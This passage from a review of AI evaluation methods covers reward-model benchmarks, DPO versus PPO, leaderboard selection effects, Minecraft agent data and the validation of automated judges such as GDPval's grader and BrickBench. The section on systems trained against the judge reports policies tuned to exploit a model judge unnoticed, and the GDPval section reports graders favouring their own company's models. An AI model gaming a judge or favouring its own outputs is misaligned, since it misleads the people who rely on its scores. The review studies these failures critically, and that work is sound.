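Benchmarks also tend to look most predictive in the papers that introduce them. *R-Align* proposes a score that also checks the reasoning behind each judgement, and reports a correlation of 0.947. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Its own benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in the results, while an older multilingual one explained under 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that it beats other benchmarks. These claims may all be true for the tasks tested, but the original RewardBench did less well when others examined it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which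 introduced a rival benchmark, found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after training.

Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They advise researchers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the finished model. It also makes sense to measure accuracy on fresh answers from the policy in question, and to train at least a few policies before declaring one reward model better than another.

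### Comparing training methods on fixed preference data

With a fixed set of comparisons, researchers can test several training algorithms without paying for new judgements. The best-known example is testing PPO against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. Malik and colleagues compared the two, using a starting model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A model trained with DPO on the same comparisons scored 60.3, and the best PPO model scored higher.

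PPO scored higher, but the two methods were not tuned equally. The PPO result was the best from 17 reward models, a range of settings and several points during training, whereas the DPO result came from one model that had already been released. A fairer summary is that PPO scored about the same as DPO with most of the decent reward models.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found differences of a similar size in a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which tested both algorithms on several preference datasets. PPO outperformed DPO by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general use, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more from better preference data than from switching algorithms.

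The ranking of methods can also change between set-ups, as it did in robomimic between human and machine-made recordings. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared variants of DPO using different starting models and sets of answers. In one set-up, a variant called ORPO had a win rate of 14.7% against a reference model, while another called IPO had 11.8%. In a different set-up, IPO was ahead, with 35.6% to ORPO's 28.5%. Both the model and the answers had changed, so either could be responsible.

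Label errors can favour one algorithm over another. Suppose 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random. An algorithm that learns mainly from what many similar pairs have in common will still learn the right preference, but less strongly. An algorithm that fits every label closely will learn some of the mistakes, though on clean data this might help it pick up finer distinctions. A simple check is to flip another 10% of the labels and retrain the methods. If their ranking changes, the original result may have depended on how noisy the dataset was.

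Answers from older models put DPO at a particular disadvantage. In its basic form, DPO learns only from the answers in the dataset, which the current model might never write. PPO uses those answers to train the reward model, then trains the current model on new answers it generates. The two methods may therefore learn from different answers even when given the same dataset. A fairer test would include a version of DPO in which the current model writes new answers and PPO's reward model chooses between them. If that version catches up with PPO, the new answers explain the gap.

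*Contamination* is the presence of test material in training data. Malik and colleagues tried to prevent it by checking all their prompts for overlap with 20 common tests and taking about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations. They also found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the old version. Overlap checks only find copied prompts, so they would miss a developer who tried 30 training recipes and kept the one with the best test score.

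### Public chat leaderboards

The same selection problem can arise when a test uses fresh human judgements. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's policies gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models in the ranking.

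The researchers' main complaint was that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than 30%. In their experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

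Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the rating, even when the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. On the site's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, which is small but enough to change the order among closely matched models.

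The operators, then called LMArena, replied that this kind of calculation is circular, because if the versions really differ, testing them helps a company find the one that people like best, and its high score is deserved. They added that private testing was open to all developers, that they published scores only for publicly available models, and that the large gain from training on the site's data came from a different benchmark, judged by a language model.

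The first point is a good one. Private testing produces some real improvement and some luck, and readers can't tell how much of each from the number of versions tested. New votes can separate the two. If a tenth of the votes behind a rating date from before the company chose which version to release, the 20-point error shrinks to two points, and it disappears if the operators discard those early votes. The claim about public models is less convincing, because the version of Llama 4 that Meta advertised with a high Arena score was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, that differed from the model it released. The operators later tightened their policies. Publishing the number of private versions alongside each score would let readers judge the remaining concerns.

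### What became of the Minecraft data

The most impressive later result from recorded Minecraft play uses OpenAI's general gameplay recordings from contractors, not BEDD. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of these recordings. Dreamer 4 first learns a *world model*, which predicts how the screen will change after each action. It then practises within these predictions using reinforcement learning, and plays the real game only when tested.

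Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 hour-long test episodes (0.7%), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The intermediate steps provide firmer evidence. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent built by training Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, to imitate the same recordings.

The researchers also tested Dreamer 4 before its practice inside the world model, with the data and pretrained network unchanged. The practised version did better, especially on the harder steps, and this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of that practice. The comparison with VPT is looser, because Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth of VPT's 270,000 hours of video but received prompts naming each intermediate goal, which VPT did not. Hafner and colleagues therefore included a cloning agent without prompts as a closer match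 for VPT. They trained Dreamer 4 on at least 256 specialised chips, so its success is weak evidence of what a team could do within BASALT's limits.

Dreamer 4 also relied on logs of game events, such as a player obtaining an item, for its rewards. BEDD contains only images and actions. Even with logs, Minecraft records no event when a house matches its village. To apply the approach to the BASALT tasks, researchers would have to base the reward on human judgement.

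When Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but included the recorded actions for only 100 hours of it, the model achieved between 85% and 100% of the benefit of having every action, depending on the measure. Combining a small set of commissioned recordings that include key presses with plentiful video from the internet might therefore provide much of that benefit.

Researchers have reused BEDD's demonstrations in smaller ways. *MineDreamer* (Zhou, 2024) included the cave recordings in the training data for an agent that follows instructions. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024) used frames from the videos to test a data compression method. *MineStudio* (2024) packages a different set of demonstrations, OpenAI's contractor recordings, with software for training and testing agents.

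Newer Minecraft benchmarks mostly use a program to judge whether an agent has succeeded. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose AI models on 813 tasks, using rules that check, for example, whether the agent holds a certain item or has entered a certain area. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78% of the simple tasks but only 24% of those with unstated intermediate steps. The comparison is weakened because the same model helped to generate the tasks, and the people who checked them watched its attempts. If these people were more likely to approve tasks that the model had completed, the benchmark would favour it. Ju and colleagues reply that fixed rules and human checks make such bias less likely, but they could test this by having a rival model generate some of the tasks.

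Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, built a suite of over 800 tasks because earlier researchers had used their own private data to test different ways of representing a model's actions. In one representation, the model names an object and its position on the screen; in another, it describes a movement such as turning left. No representation was best for every kind of task, so almost any of them could have come out best on a smaller benchmark.

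Programmed checks make it practical to test hundreds of tasks, and they give everyone the same answer. But they lead benchmark designers to choose tasks a program can check, which excludes judging whether a waterfall is beautiful.

No method published since the 2022 competition appears to have received new human ratings on the BASALT tasks. The closest case, *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), describes UniTeam's agent under a new name and reports the human ratings from the competition. For new tests in the cave task, Malato, Leopold and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise caves and counted an attempt as a success if the agent stayed in one for five seconds. Their agent succeeded in 43% of attempts, against 33% for the best version of VPT fine-tuned by cloning. With three attempts in each of 20 worlds, that gap has a standard error of about nine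 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. They also chose worlds they knew had caves and disabled the key that ends an episode. These changes applied to every agent but removed part of the original task, which was to recognise a cave and stop.

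## Replacing human judges with automated ones

Cost is one likely reason BASALT agents have had no new human ratings since 2022. BEDD's comparisons cover only its 17 players, so every new agent needs new human comparisons, at roughly $1,750 for 360. A team can afford that for one finished agent, but ranking 50 versions during development would require 18,000 comparisons, costing about $88,000 and taking some 1,600 hours of human work.

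An *automated judge* is a model that compares attempts in place of a person. It can be a reward model, but many automated judges are general-purpose models that receive two attempts and written instructions. Milani and colleagues hope that others will use BEDD's comparisons to develop such judges. They want automated judging to give quick feedback while a team is working on an agent, "not to replace human evaluations", and their benchmark rules require human judges for the final result.

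### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on an automated judge, a team has to find out how well it matches people on comparisons it was not developed on. With BEDD, the check could go like this:

1. Set aside every comparison that involves certain players, such as GoUp and UniTeam. A random split would put videos of the same players in both parts, so it wouldn't show how the judge handles an unfamiliar agent.
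2. Develop the judge on the remaining comparisons. This includes writing its instructions and deciding how many images it receives from each video. Then stop changing it.
3. Run the judge on the held-out pairs twice, swapping the sides the second time. If its answer changes with the sides, count that pair as a draw.
4. Have at least two new people judge the same pairs, and compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. BEDD's own data can't supply the second figure, because it appears to have only one valid judgement per pair.
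5. Repeat the check on agents built after the judge was finished.

Each BEDD player has about 225 decisive comparisons. If an automated judge agrees with the human judges on 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about five percentage points.

Even a precise figure of 80% would not show that the judge ranks the best methods correctly. Suppose there are five agents, A to E, and 100 comparisons for each of the ten pairings.

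| Pairing | Comparisons | Judge matches people | People's choices | Judge's choices |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 40 | A wins 70 to 30 | B wins 70 to 30 |
| The other nine pairings | 900 | 760 | A and B do equally well | A and B do equally well |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | A comes first | B comes first |

Suppose an automated judge agrees with people on 80% of all comparisons but ranks agent B first, while people rank agent A first. This could happen if A and B are both far better than the other agents, which makes most comparisons easy, and B has some feature that the judge overrates. Teams should therefore report agreement separately for close comparisons between strong agents.

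The type of error a judge makes matters as much as the number of errors. Random errors pull win rates towards 50%, as careless annotators' errors do. A team can make up for them by collecting more comparisons, which are cheap when a model does the judging. But if the judge consistently favours longer videos or brighter colours, more comparisons will make the wrong result look more certain.

### GDPval

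*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, shows how such a check works on professional tasks. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, which serves as the demonstration. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and each task took them about seven hours. OpenAI released the requests and reference files for 220 tasks.

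For these 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating another model takes around 2,000 hours of expert time, about seven times the labour that all of BEDD's comparisons took.

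OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. To measure agreement, the researchers scored each judgment as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two judgments with scores $H$ and $A$ is $1-|H-A|$, so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. The automated grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

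That five-point gap understates the difference in accuracy. Ignore ties, and suppose that each expert gives the answer most experts would give with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.708,\quad\text{so}\quad q\approx 0.82.$$

If the grader gives that answer with probability $a$, its agreement with a single expert is

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)=0.657,\quad\text{so}\quad a\approx 0.74.$$

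On these assumptions, the grader gets 26% of comparisons wrong and an expert gets 18% wrong. A perfect grader would agree with individual experts 82% of the time, so a grader can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other.

Agreement also depends on the quality of the model being graded. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons. If ties were rare, a grader that always chose the professional would match the experts on almost 88% of these comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, which they attribute to how easily graders can tell those models' work from a professional's. They did not correct for chance agreement because they considered the usual statistics less suited to ordered scores, but weighted kappa handles ordered scores.

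The grader agreed with experts less when it graded work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. Lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader scored that work too high or too low, but it is worrying when a company's model grades the company's other models.

The researchers also left 12 of the 220 tasks out of automated grading. Some required the internet or programming languages other than Python, and others involved fonts or sounds that the grader could not handle properly. The researchers still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader "a full substitute".

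Even if an automated judge reproduced the experts' choices perfectly, the resulting win rate would count a dangerous mistake and a disputed loss equally. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work catastrophic about 3% of the time, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer, and better than the professional's 23% of the time.

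#### Rankings that use only a model judge

Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of AI tests, has since added GDPval's public tasks but leaves the scoring to the user. According to Inspect Evals, OpenAI's grading server calculates the win rate against professionals.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which a model judge compares two models' work and the results become Elo ratings. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro when the company added the test to its index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856.

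Each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 27 points, and a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are effectively tied. The ratings come only from comparisons between models, so they can't show whether any of the models has caught up with the professionals.

### BrickBench

Visual design resembles the village house task more than office work does. *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on 300 written prompts for LEGO models, such as a pelican riding a bicycle. A program checks whether pieces overlap and whether the model stays upright. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, answers yes-or-no questions about whether each build contains what the prompt asked for.

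To assess design quality, a model judge looks at four views of each of two builds and picks the better one. It judges without the prompt so that its choice depends on how the pieces are used, not on the subject. It sees every pair in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model converts its choices into ratings.

To check this judge, the researchers recruited 102 people, who each compared 40 pairs of builds made by nine of the agents. Ratings based on these 4,080 judgements put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as the model judge did. However, the judge was more decisive than people. Its ratings imply that it would prefer GPT-6 Astra's design to that of the weakest agent, GLM 5.3 Flash, in about 96% of pairs, which is more often than people would.

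The check against human judgments is weakest at the top of the ranking, where a mistake would matter most. In the combined ranking, which averages design with faithfulness to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra leads with 1297 points, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 1293 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1249. The last two came out after the human study, so it did not include them. Kulits and colleagues point out that both have ratings within the range on which they validated the judge.

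But that range had a large gap at the top. Among the nine agents in the human study, Astra had a design rating of 1299 and the next best, Claude Opus 5, had 1108, so the judge only had to recognise a clear winner. The two newer agents have design ratings of 1286 and 1287, and nobody has checked whether the judge ranks agents this close to Astra the way people would. A new study of just these three agents would be a good use of human judges.

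Another experiment shows why the program's checks are needed. The researchers removed the tools that help agents make buildable models. Without them, the builds of one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 156 overlapping pairs of pieces, and fewer than 1% of the builds were valid. Yet the agent's combined rating rose by 62 points. The judge works from pictures, which may not show that two bricks occupy the same space. People looking at the same pictures would probably miss this too.

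The researchers also asked five people familiar with LEGO design to pick the human design from pairs of one human and one machine design. They were right in 323 of 360 cases. Kulits and colleagues interpret this as a gap in design quality, which is plausible, but people can recognise a machine's design without thinking it worse. The two designs in a pair also showed different subjects, and some of the machine designs came from two older, much weaker systems. The model judge never compared human designs with machine designs, so its ratings don't measure this gap.

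Programmed checks also need human review. Ju and colleagues report that people approved only 78% of the AI-written tasks for the Minecraft benchmark MineExplorer, rejecting those with poor scenes or scoring rules that did not match the intended goal.

### A statistical test for replacing annotators

An agreement figure doesn't say how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who have labelled a shared sample, typically of 50 to 100 items, and asks whether the model matches the group about as well as one of its members does. For comparisons, it works like this:

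1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, count how many of the others gave the same answer as the model, and how many gave the same answer as the annotator left out.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as this annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
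4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the others 15 times, the expert left out is closer 20 times, and they tie 65 times. The model's share is 80% and the expert's is 85%. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.059, so with an allowance of 0.2 the test statistic is

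$$t=\frac{0.05-0.20}{0.059}\approx -2.5,$$

and the model wins against this expert. With an allowance of 0.1, the statistic would be only about −0.8, and it would not win. Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than a person, and "much" depends on the allowance. Since experts cost the most, the test is most lenient where human judgement is most skilled. A team that cares more about errors than about money should choose a smaller allowance before looking at the results.

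Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On eight of them, at least one model passed with plain instructions. None passed on SummEval, a set of summary ratings, until the researchers added four worked examples to the instructions. No model passed with any of the approaches tried on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Of the ten datasets, MT-Bench is the most like the comparisons used to rank methods. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

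Results also varied between questions within a dataset. For pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An automated judge for BASALT would likewise need a separate check for each type of question, because it might reliably detect whether a pen has a gate but be poor at judging whether a house suits its village.

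When annotators disagree strongly, even a good model is unlikely to pass, because the other annotators provide no stable standard to match. Calderon and colleagues see such a failure as a useful warning about unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. For matters of taste, it may just mean that the standard test is the wrong one. The test defines the best possible judge as one that always gives the majority's answer, so a model could pass while ignoring a minority with good reasons for its view.

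Running the test on one BASALT task would require three people to judge the same 100 pairs, which would cost about $1,460 at BEDD's average price. The result would apply only to the kinds of attempts in the sample. An agent that has a new style or makes a new kind of mistake would need a new check.

### Systems trained against the judge

New checks are most needed when developers use the judge's scores to improve their systems. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that systems tuned against a model judge got higher scores both from that judge and from judges not used in the tuning, and that people rarely noticed anything odd about the answers.

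Developers can unintentionally cause a milder version of this problem. A team that tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to select whatever the judge overrates. The same process made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries worse as they optimised harder against a fixed reward model.

An automated judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that it will agree with them on outputs selected or trained to score well with it. Using a second judge to evaluate the final system avoids errors unique to the first, but not errors the two share. New human comparisons of the final system are a better check, because the system has not been optimised against those people's answers.

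### People, models or both

Using a model as the only judge is easiest to justify during development, when a developer wants to know whether a recent change broke the agent. A judge that is right three times out of four can detect a large drop in quality within minutes, and the developer can rerun it on every version with the same instructions. If the judge is wrong, the developer loses some time but hasn't published an incorrect result.

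The case for human judges is stronger for a published ranking, because the methods near the top are usually close, their developers may have used a similar automated judge in training, and readers will take the result as showing what people prefer. Using only human judges also makes sense when there are few methods to compare. Judging three finalists on all four tasks would take about 1,080 comparisons and cost around $5,260 at BEDD's prices. Few research groups could afford to do the same for GDPval.

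Combining human and model judgments can correct a model judge's bias. Suppose a model judge compares a new agent with a baseline on 2,000 pairs and picks the new agent in 62%. People then judge a random 200 of these pairs and pick the new agent in 56%, while the model picked it in 63% of the same 200. The model therefore overstated the new agent's win rate by seven points, and the corrected estimate is $62-7=55\%$. The sample has to be random, because a correction based only on pairs that are difficult for the model would not apply to the rest.

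How much human work this saves depends on how often the model and a person disagree about the same pair. With people alone, 200 comparisons would give a standard error of 3.5 points. If the model disagrees with them on 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, about the same as doubling the number of human comparisons. At 25% disagreement, the error is 3.7 points, slightly worse than without the model. More refined corrections avoid this loss by giving a weak judge less weight, but such a judge still improves the estimate little. GDPval's experts disagreed with each other more than 10% of the time, so on tasks like these even an excellent judge would save only a modest amount of human work.

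Models can save far more money by screening versions before people compare them. A team with 50 versions of an agent could use a model judge to choose the best three and pay people to compare only those, which reduces the cost from about $88,000 to $5,260. The main risk is that the judge discards a version people would have preferred. The team might notice this if it adds two or three randomly chosen rejects to the human comparisons. If people like one of the rejects as much as the judge's top three, the team should fix the judge before using it to choose again.
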